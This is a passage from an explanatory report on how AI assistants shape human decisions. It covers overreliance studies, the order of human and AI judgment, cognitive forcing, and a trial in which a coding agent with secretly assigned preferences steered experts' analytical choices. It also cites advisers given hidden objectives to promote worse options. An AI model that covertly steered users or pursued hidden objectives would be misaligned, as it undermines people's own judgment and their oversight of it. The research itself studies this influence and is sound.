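| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. Under the payment rule, the averages imply a loss of about 36 cents over six questions for people with AI, compared with 3 cents for people without it. Results were similar in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

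People with AI were also much more confident in their answers, though most of those answers were wrong. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, their average rating without money at stake was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

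Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. They may have known from experience that assistants are usually right about films, and some stronger models got most of these questions right. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts its answer will usually do better than one who says "I don't know". Nobody has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually good, and the experiments don't estimate how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use.

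Even so, the results suggest that an available answer changes the question a person asks. Someone who can't remember the colour of the turtle would normally notice that and not answer. Once an assistant has said "green", she may accept it because she can think of nothing against it, without considering whether she knows enough to answer. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from simple trust in the AI, or from a feeling that it's easier to commit to an answer once one is available.

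For the person who asks what to do about her job, the equivalent of "I don't know" might be to wait a month or find out whether her manager is leaving. If an assistant advises her to resign, she could forget that waiting is possible. But deciding whether to resign is very different from answering film trivia, and a person with much more than 10 cents at stake might well stop to think.

### What people say they would keep

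In a survey, Wheeler and colleagues described 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life and asked people how much of each they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted the AI to do nothing for nearly a third of the mental-health tasks, compared with about a tenth of the travel tasks. They were divided on personal finance, where 17 per cent of answers were for the AI to do the entire task and 19 per cent were for it to do none.

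After adjusting for other factors such as trust, the researchers found no detectable relationship between how much of a task people wanted to hand over and its importance to their identity, its importance to other people's well-being, or their worries about privacy. People wanted to keep more of a task if they feared that automating it would make life less fulfilling, but this effect was small compared with that of trust in the agent. The respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, and 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

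*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined whether people choose advisers for their conclusions or their reasons. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each. For someone who valued friendship above achievement, they would say:

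- go, because being there shows that you care about her (matching both conclusion and reasons)
- go, because keeping your word is good for your reputation (matching the conclusion only)
- stay at home, because you can be a better friend if you don't overstretch yourself (matching the reasons only).

When asked whom they would consult, people chose the third adviser, who shared their values but recommended the opposite course, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the first 31 per cent of the time and the second 29 per cent, so shared reasons made no clear difference when the adviser already agreed with their conclusion. One explanation is that people ask for advice partly to hear a good case for the other side.

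The result may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred conclusion from the questionnaire instead of asking what she would do. Someone who values friendship may still think she should prepare her presentation tonight, in which case the third adviser agrees with her. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people like being contradicted than that they care about more than a match with their general values.

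The preference for the third adviser disappeared when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was a clear favourite. People refused all three in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The drafting tasks were different, but the consulting and acting figures come from the same six situations, so the rise from 12 to 38 per cent reflects the adviser's role. This is consistent with people weighing the possible harm, since they can ignore bad advice, but a bad action may do harm before anyone can step in.

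These answers are about imagined choices. People preferred to use AI on 33 per cent of tasks, but others used it on 47 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that people will keep as much for themselves as they say.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Wheeler and colleagues summarise older research that found two tendencies that seem to conflict. In algorithm aversion, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to use it, even if it still outperforms humans. In algorithm appreciation, people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. The kind of task explains part of the difference. People rely less on algorithms for questions they regard as subjective, and they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. The low scores for mental health in the 2026 survey fit this pattern.

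The film experiments look like an extreme case of appreciation. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, and their participants deferred far more. But the comparison is loose, because many of those participants probably had no estimate of their own.

Aversion to an AI depends on seeing its mistakes. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* saw every mistake, yet on average they revised their beliefs too little, which would be surprising if they were strongly averse. However, that average includes reactions to both successes and failures, so it could hide a sharper reaction to failures. In the film experiments, participants apparently got no feedback between questions, so they had little chance to become averse.

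Judgment calls rarely provide that chance either. If the head teacher lets the assistant choose a reading scheme, she won't find out next month whether another would have been better. She will have to judge the assistant largely by tasks where mistakes are easy to see, such as letters to parents. She could then trust its choice of scheme too much after a run of good letters, or reject a sound choice because of one misspelt name.

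## How the order of human and AI judgment changes the result

Once the head teacher has decided to ask the assistant about reading schemes, she can still choose when to ask. She could read the brochures and pick a favourite before asking, or she could ask first and read the brochures with its answer in mind. She would see the same material either way, but she might decide differently, because the first answer, whether hers or the assistant's, could anchor her.

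### Measuring the pull

Psychologists usually measure the pull of advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them the advice and then asking again. The weight on advice is

(final answer − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate).

Suppose the head teacher thinks her staff will need 40 hours of training for a new scheme. The assistant's figure is 60, and she settles on 50. Her weight on advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice, 1 if she had adopted it, and negative if she had moved away from it.

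A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If her errors and the assistant's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate answer is

(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (its typical error)²].

A person who revises her estimate after seeing an assistant's should move halfway toward it if the two are equally accurate. If she is typically off by 10 hours and the assistant by 5, she should move 100/125, or 0.8, of the way. People usually move only about a third of the way, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54 per cent of the way.

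Suppose she had asked the assistant first, seen the 60 and answered 50. On her own she might have said 40, which would make her weight on advice 0.5, or 30, which would make it 0.67, or 50, which would make it zero. Nobody can tell which, including her, because she never made her own estimate. To study this order, researchers have to get people's own estimates on another occasion or compare groups that worked in different orders.

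Rosbach and colleagues took the first approach with 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The specialists judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round.

For a given earlier estimate by the specialist, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final answer about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. The specialist's own earlier estimate had slightly more influence, at 5.7 points without the countdown and 5.0 with it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

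These figures may overstate the anchoring, because no group judged the images twice without AI. A second look alone could have moved some estimates closer to the AI's, at least where the AI was about right. Hurried estimates probably also vary more between attempts, which could explain part of the countdown's effect.

The AI reduced the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It helped less with judging whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25 per cent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, specialists switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all assisted assessments. Switches from right to wrong were no more common under time pressure,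 but the resulting estimates had an average error of 28 points instead of 19.

### Radiologists who answered first

In an earlier experiment, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's results and could change their minds.

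The software put a red triangle beside any finding that the AI scored at 60 per cent confidence or higher. Findings just above and just below that cutoff had nearly the same score, but only those above it had a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 per cent just below the cutoff to 48 per cent just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent. They had given nearly all their answers before seeing any triangles, so most of that 15-point rise presumably came from the X-rays themselves. The other group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect.

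Seeing the AI's answer first had little effect on how often radiologists agreed with it about findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67 per cent of the radiologists' answers agreed with it in the AI-first group and 65 per cent in the other group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent.

Seeing the AI's judgment first seemed to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, the AI-first group scored 96 per cent when the AI was right, compared with 94 for the other group, and 62 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 66. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent, though a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference.

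The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate overall. People can anchor on their own first answer too. Answering first protected these radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes, but they also missed many of its corrections. Answering first didn't take them noticeably longer, though they rated the AI as less useful.

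### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a task closer to the head teacher's than naming what is on an X-ray, which has a right answer. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet.

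Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for only the first third of the time, some for only the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. After writing, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember. The one-sidedness score is the difference between the number of valid arguments for and against the offer.

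| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people who began alone did best. The interaction between access and time was statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain why the effect of timing differed so much between the two cases. But none of the differences between pairs of essay scores in the 30-minute column was significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best order depends on the time available, but weaker evidence that starting alone is better when people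 have plenty of time.

Even with 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access did significantly better than those with late access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. Late access may have come too late to be useful, since 38 per cent of that group said they made little or no use of it.

The extra 20 minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for people with none, but by only 0.7 for those with early access and 1.2 for those with continuous access. This may be because people who started with the chatbot had hardly any more arguments of their own after 30 minutes than after 10, while those who started alone had about two more. People with continuous access also consulted fewer documents while writing (2.4, compared with 3.6 for people without the chatbot). Most people with early access said they used it to summarise or check documents,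 not to make the decision, so apparently even a summary can narrow what someone goes on to consider.

When given 30 minutes, people with continuous AI access recalled significantly fewer documents than people with no access. People with early access recalled fewer by a similar amount, but that difference is less certain.

The chatbot seems to have been most useful late in the task, as a source of objections. People with late access wrote about as many arguments as people without the chatbot, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of two arguments for it. People with continuous access also wrote less one-sided essays, but Zhi and colleagues suggest this was because those essays contained fewer arguments.

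These scores measure the reasoning people wrote down. They couldn't account for whether accepting the offer was the right decision, because that is a judgment call. An essay with fewer arguments might still reach a wiser conclusion.

### Ideas and ownership

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can worsen a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write three ideas of their own first.

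People who used the model from the beginning produced ideas with wording closer to the model's. Part of that difference follows from the design, because people can't borrow from suggestions they haven't seen. Those who used the model from the beginning also listed fewer ideas, 3.9 on average against 5.6, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). The variety within each person's list didn't differ significantly either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that early use leaves people with fewer or narrower ideas.

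The order had a clearer effect on how people felt about the work. On seven-point scales, those who began alone rated their ownership of the result at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for those who used the model from the start, and gave themselves more credit (4.3 against 3.4). The second group also rated their own creativity lower after the task than before it. They could keep using the model to the end, so Qin and colleagues compared continuous use with late use. The results don't show what would happen if people started with the model and then had to continue without it.

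### Making people think first

If seeing the AI's advice first makes people accept bad advice, a designer could delay showing it. Psychologists call this kind of intervention cognitive forcing. It interrupts a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. One version makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs, which controlled when people saw an AI's suggestion, in a study of 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, then chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the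 third they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, or had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent with these designs, but people without AI managed 49 per cent, so a good deal of overreliance remained. These figures pool the three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

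Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A designer who introduces forcing is therefore assuming that accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

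People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though those two differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its design by user ratings could easily pick one that encourages more overreliance.

The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that is roughly how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone, so the evidence that forcing helps people more if they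 enjoy mental effort comes from the harder part of the task, choosing the best substitute.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

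Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, got better results by asking people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. They assigned 214 people to four groups. One had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel more demanding. Adding the question about changing a step brought no further benefit, although users thought it was more helpful than the one about assumptions.

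Asking people about assumptions doesn't require them to have an answer of their own, so it suits someone new to a subject. The head teacher may not know which reading scheme is best, but if she has to say what the assistant's comparison assumes, she may notice that it gives equal weight to test results and ease of teaching.

### When the assistant should answer first

An agent can set the order without anyone choosing it, by proposing an answer before the user has looked at the question. Sometimes it is better for the AI to go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in 2026 with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs and comment on the differences. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent using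 only conventional resources. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference reliably. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

A possible reason is that the AI's opinion was less independent when it came second, because the clinicians had already typed in their own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the clinician. Some of the gap may instead be because clinicians who had already seen the AI's list had a reason to add something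 different. Still, people who want an independent second opinion would be wise to ask the AI without including their own answer.

The case for asking the assistant first is strongest when it is much more accurate than the person and she can't tell which disagreements she is right about. In the example of the doctor and the assistant who disagreed on 25 of 100 X-rays, she was right on 10 of those and it was right on 15. If she answered first, then changed her mind in only 5 per cent of disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, and picked those no better than at random, she would get about 80 right, the same as without the assistant.

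A tight deadline is another good reason to consult the AI first, since a person who tries to form a view beforehand may have no time left to use the advice. Being new to a subject is a weaker reason. The people writing about the contaminated water, who knew nothing about the case beforehand, seemed to do at least as well by starting with the documents as by starting with the AI when they had half an hour to spare.

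Asking the assistant first also makes more sense when only the result matters. People who will have to remember the material or defend the choice have more reason to begin alone. So do students, who may learn more by attempting a problem before seeing the explanation, and people whose job is to check the assistant. If a hospital wants a radiologist's reading as a safeguard against the AI's errors, she should record it before she sees the AI's answer, because otherwise she may repeat its mistake.

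The conditions can differ between parts of a decision. The head teacher could write down what she wants a scheme to do for the children before she opens the assistant, which might take five minutes and requires no knowledge of the schemes. She could then let the assistant go first on finding schemes and comparing prices, where she has no view of her own for it to influence and can check the figures against the brochures.

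## How choices made along the way settle the final decision

The head teacher could let an assistant do the searching and scoring and keep the final pick for herself. But if she accepts the assistant's criteria, shortlist and weights, her pick may amount to taking the scheme with the highest total. She could still choose another scheme, but she would find no reason to in the table. Her case may not fit a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

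### Four choices and a threshold

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, used a task with the same structure. A fictional farming cooperative subsidises an advisory service, which about 40 per cent of its members have joined. The board wants to extend the service to every farm if it raises productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and otherwise to end it. An analyst has to make four choices before she has a figure to compare with that threshold. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

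| Choice | Options | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice may raise spending as well as harvests |
| Comparison method | How farms changed after joining, relative to other farms (difference-in-differences), or how productive they are now, adjusted for known differences | Farms that joined may already have been better run |
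| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Farms that expected to gain most may have joined first |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Large and small farms may gain different amounts |

Suppose the cooperative has 80 small farms that each produce 1 unit and 20 large farms that each produce 16. The service raises output by 6 per cent on small farms and 1 per cent on large ones. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 per cent, so the board extends the service. If farms are weighted by production, the gain is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 per cent, so the board ends it. Both figures are correct, because the first is the average farm's gain and the second is the growth in the cooperative's total output.

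Four choices with two options each allow 16 different analyses. An analyst could make all four choices without thinking about the board's decision, and then find that only one recommendation fits her result.

### Same data, different answers

Researchers disagree about such choices even when they work without AI. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Neither the teams' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor peer ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread.

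Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' findings ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The researchers catalogued each team's decisions, but these explained very little of the variation. So knowing a few prominent choices isn't generally enough to predict a conclusion, and much may depend on small decisions that nobody thinks to list.

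Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, who repeated the immigration exercise with coding agents, note that researchers' conclusions differ especially when the core concepts can be interpreted broadly. "Productivity" is one such concept, and the cooperative's board had not defined it. AI agents' results can also vary with their methods. When the British innovation charity Nesta had an agent redo a difference-in-differences analysis, modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100 per cent. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent did not conclude this in any of its runs.

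### The coin-flip trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues studied who makes these choices when an expert works with an agent. They asked 50 people with experience in causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data, to analyse the cooperative's figures and write a recommendation. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

For each participant, coin flips determined which option the agent favoured on the four analytical choices and on the recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

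Participants chose the agent's option on 86 per cent of the analytical choices, whereas someone who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the figure for each choice: 92 per cent for the outcome, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison method and 81 for the farms covered. Put another way, participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83).

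The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of participants recommended an extension, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is weak evidence of a direct effect, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large one.

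The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices, however, correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service. (Participants could also propose a one-year trial.) Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so knowing the agent's preferences, which were set at random, eliminated just over half the errors. This is probably because there was little left to decide once an estimate was clearly above or below the threshold. A participant could therefore reject everything the agent said about the recommendation and still make the one that its earlier advice favoured.

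The 82 per cent figure comes from an exploratory analysis of at most 50 recommendations, so its margin of error is at least 10 points either way. The task also made such a result more likely, because each choice could move the estimate by several points and the threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. If all 16 analyses had shown a gain of 10 per cent or more, the agent's preferences could have changed the estimate but would have had little effect on the recommendation.

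### What happened before each choice

KIberblick reports that on 77 per cent of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39 per cent, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no view for the agent to change, so the first argument they heard was for the option chosen by coin toss.

In 38 cases, participants had expressed a preference before the agent did. They switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent disagreed and 6 per cent if it agreed. According to 新智元, one of them, an analyst, had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for different options on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

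The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results changed their answers far less often than the analysts did, revising about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's. This may be because the radiologists saw only scores and red triangles, while the analysts got arguments. It may also be because an X-ray has a right answer, so a radiologist who gives up a correct reading makes a mistake, whereas an analyst can swap one defensible method for another without making one. The analysts also had the agent to do the extra coding.

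Having a view first may still have made participants somewhat less likely to defer to the agent. They kept their stated view in 40 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed with it, but went against the agent in only 14 per cent of all analytical choices. However, there were few cases of disagreement with a stated view, and people who state a view early may hold it more firmly anyway.

After the task, participants explained their choices without being able to reread the conversation. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 per cent thought they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. Yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in their answers. Their accounts would therefore be a poor guide to who was responsible for the analysis.

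### Persuaded, or going along

Participants may have followed the agent because its arguments convinced them, which would explain why they repeated those arguments. Or they may have had no preference, gone along with the agent because that was easier, and used its arguments when giving their reasons in the questionnaire. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Participants' confidence ratings don't show whether they were simply going along with the agent. Those who followed it on all four choices rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, which would look more like going along. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

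The difference may not matter much for the cooperative. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so even a participant who weighed its arguments carefully was usually weighing only one side. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have heard a good case for the opposite choice and probably accepted it.

It's less clear that following the agent was a mistake. Both options were defensible, so this was not overreliance, and an analyst with no reason to prefer either method loses nothing by taking a competent suggestion. But the delegation was premature because nobody had established what the decision was for. The choice of weights depends on whether the board cares more about the typical farmer or about total output, and neither the analyst nor the agent knew. Asking the board might have resolved this, while thinking harder about the statistics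 would not have.

The agent also seems to have prevented errors. Graders who did not know who had used AI found serious flaws in three of the 50 analyses done with the agent and in six of the 11 done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. The people who worked without AI apparently chose to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that banning the agent looks like a bad remedy.

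*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* reports less favourable results from 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Participants who delegated more work finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. In the coin-flip trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial's 50 participants were too few to rule out a moderate difference, but skill at finding errors may not help much when neither option is wrong.

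### How far the result applies

The trial's agent had instructions to take a side, while an ordinary agent might present the options more evenly or not raise the choice at all. The data were synthetic, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An experienced agronomist might have had firm views on how to measure yields. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them.

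Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, so the delay weakens that protection. Flexible analysis seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but the delay matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation.

People can also follow an assistant when some options are better than others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden objective of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it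 by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the second makes it less likely that the analysts followed the agent only because their options were equally good.

Most agents aren't assigned preferences by coin flip, as the agent in the trial was, but they can still have them. When the researchers ran the agent on the task without assigning it any preferences, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In ordinary use, the agent would therefore push nearly all analysts in the same direction, rather than in different directions as it did in the trial.

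Suppose many teams analyse the same data with this agent, and each team has an independent 86 per cent chance of following it on each choice. About 55 per cent of the teams (0.86⁴) would make the same four choices, compared with 6 per cent if they chose at random. The real figure could be lower if an agent without an assigned side argues less forcefully, or higher if it goes ahead without mentioning that there was a choice. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. The results from the 29 teams in the red-card study at least revealed how uncertain the answer was, whereas a reader might take 29 matching results for independent confirmation.

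### Making the choices visible

A reviewer who looks only for errors won't find these choices, because neither option is an error. The researchers propose marking decision points during the work and stating assumptions. They also suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial didn't test any of these remedies.

Having the agent ask for the user's view first would address the 77 per cent of choices on which the agent spoke first. But many users would have no view, and those who had one switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. Having the agent argue both sides seems more promising, since its influence came largely from arguing only one. An agent could still argue one side better than the other, and the user might not notice.

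Turner suggests keeping standing instructions in a file that tell a coding agent to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to say how the alternatives would change the conclusions. This takes much less work than it used to, because an agent can run all 16 analyses of the cooperative's data. If 15 of them put the gain above the threshold, the board doesn't need to worry about which method to use, but if they split evenly, the board has to decide what it means by productivity.

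The head teacher could do the same with her reading schemes. One scored 9 for test results and 4 for ease of teaching, and the other scored 6 and 8. The assistant can work out that the first scheme wins only if test results carry more than 57 per cent of the weight. She then only has to decide whether test results matter clearly more to her than ease of teaching, without settling on an exact weight. The calculation won't reveal a criterion missing from the table, such as whether children enjoy the books, so she would have to think of that herself or ask what the comparison leaves out.

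### Who decides in coding sessions

Software involves many such choices, and there is better evidence on who makes them in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which programming language to use.

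On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about 16 per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from users whom the classifier rated as experts at the task, compared with five from novices. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often. This fits the case for delegating execution, since people who can say exactly what they want can leave more of the work to the agent.

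These figures suggest that people usually keep the higher-level decisions, but they may overstate how much people decide for themselves. The classifier had only the transcript, which can show that a user asked for an approach after the agent argued for it, but not what she would have chosen alone. The coin-flip trial could detect that influence because the agent's preference was random. The averages also count every decision equally, so a user could make seven of ten planning decisions and leave the most important one to the agent.

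Execution decisions can matter as much as planning ones. Nesta found that when its agent worked in R, it fitted a model of effects on individuals every time, while in Python it reported effects on the population as a whole. The popular software libraries in each programming language seemed to be the reason. Someone who chose the language as a technical detail would also have chosen, without realising it, which question the analysis answered.

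*The Quiet Bundling* gives a smaller example from a class that used Claude Code to build a "council" of five companies' models. The models answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, and a chairman model combined the results into a final answer. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. This is an anecdote, but a student who had carefully chosen the five members could easily have missed that Claude Code chose which one wrote the final answer.

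Plan Mode, a feature of Claude Code, shows users the agent's plan before it acts, so they can edit or reject the whole plan instead of approving each step. Anthropic says this moves oversight towards overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment. It could help with choices like the chairman if the plan mentions them. But it also shows users the agent's approach before they have described their own, and a plan that lists only the chosen options gives them little reason to ask about the alternatives.

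## When an assistant should act, ask or hand the decision back

Most remedies for an assistant's hidden influence require the assistant to notice a choice and raise it with the user. But an assistant that raised every choice would save the user little work. Comparing four reading schemes involves dozens of small decisions, and if the assistant asked a head teacher about each one, she would do better to read the brochures herself. An assistant therefore needs a way to tell which choices to make, which to ask about and which to leave to the user.

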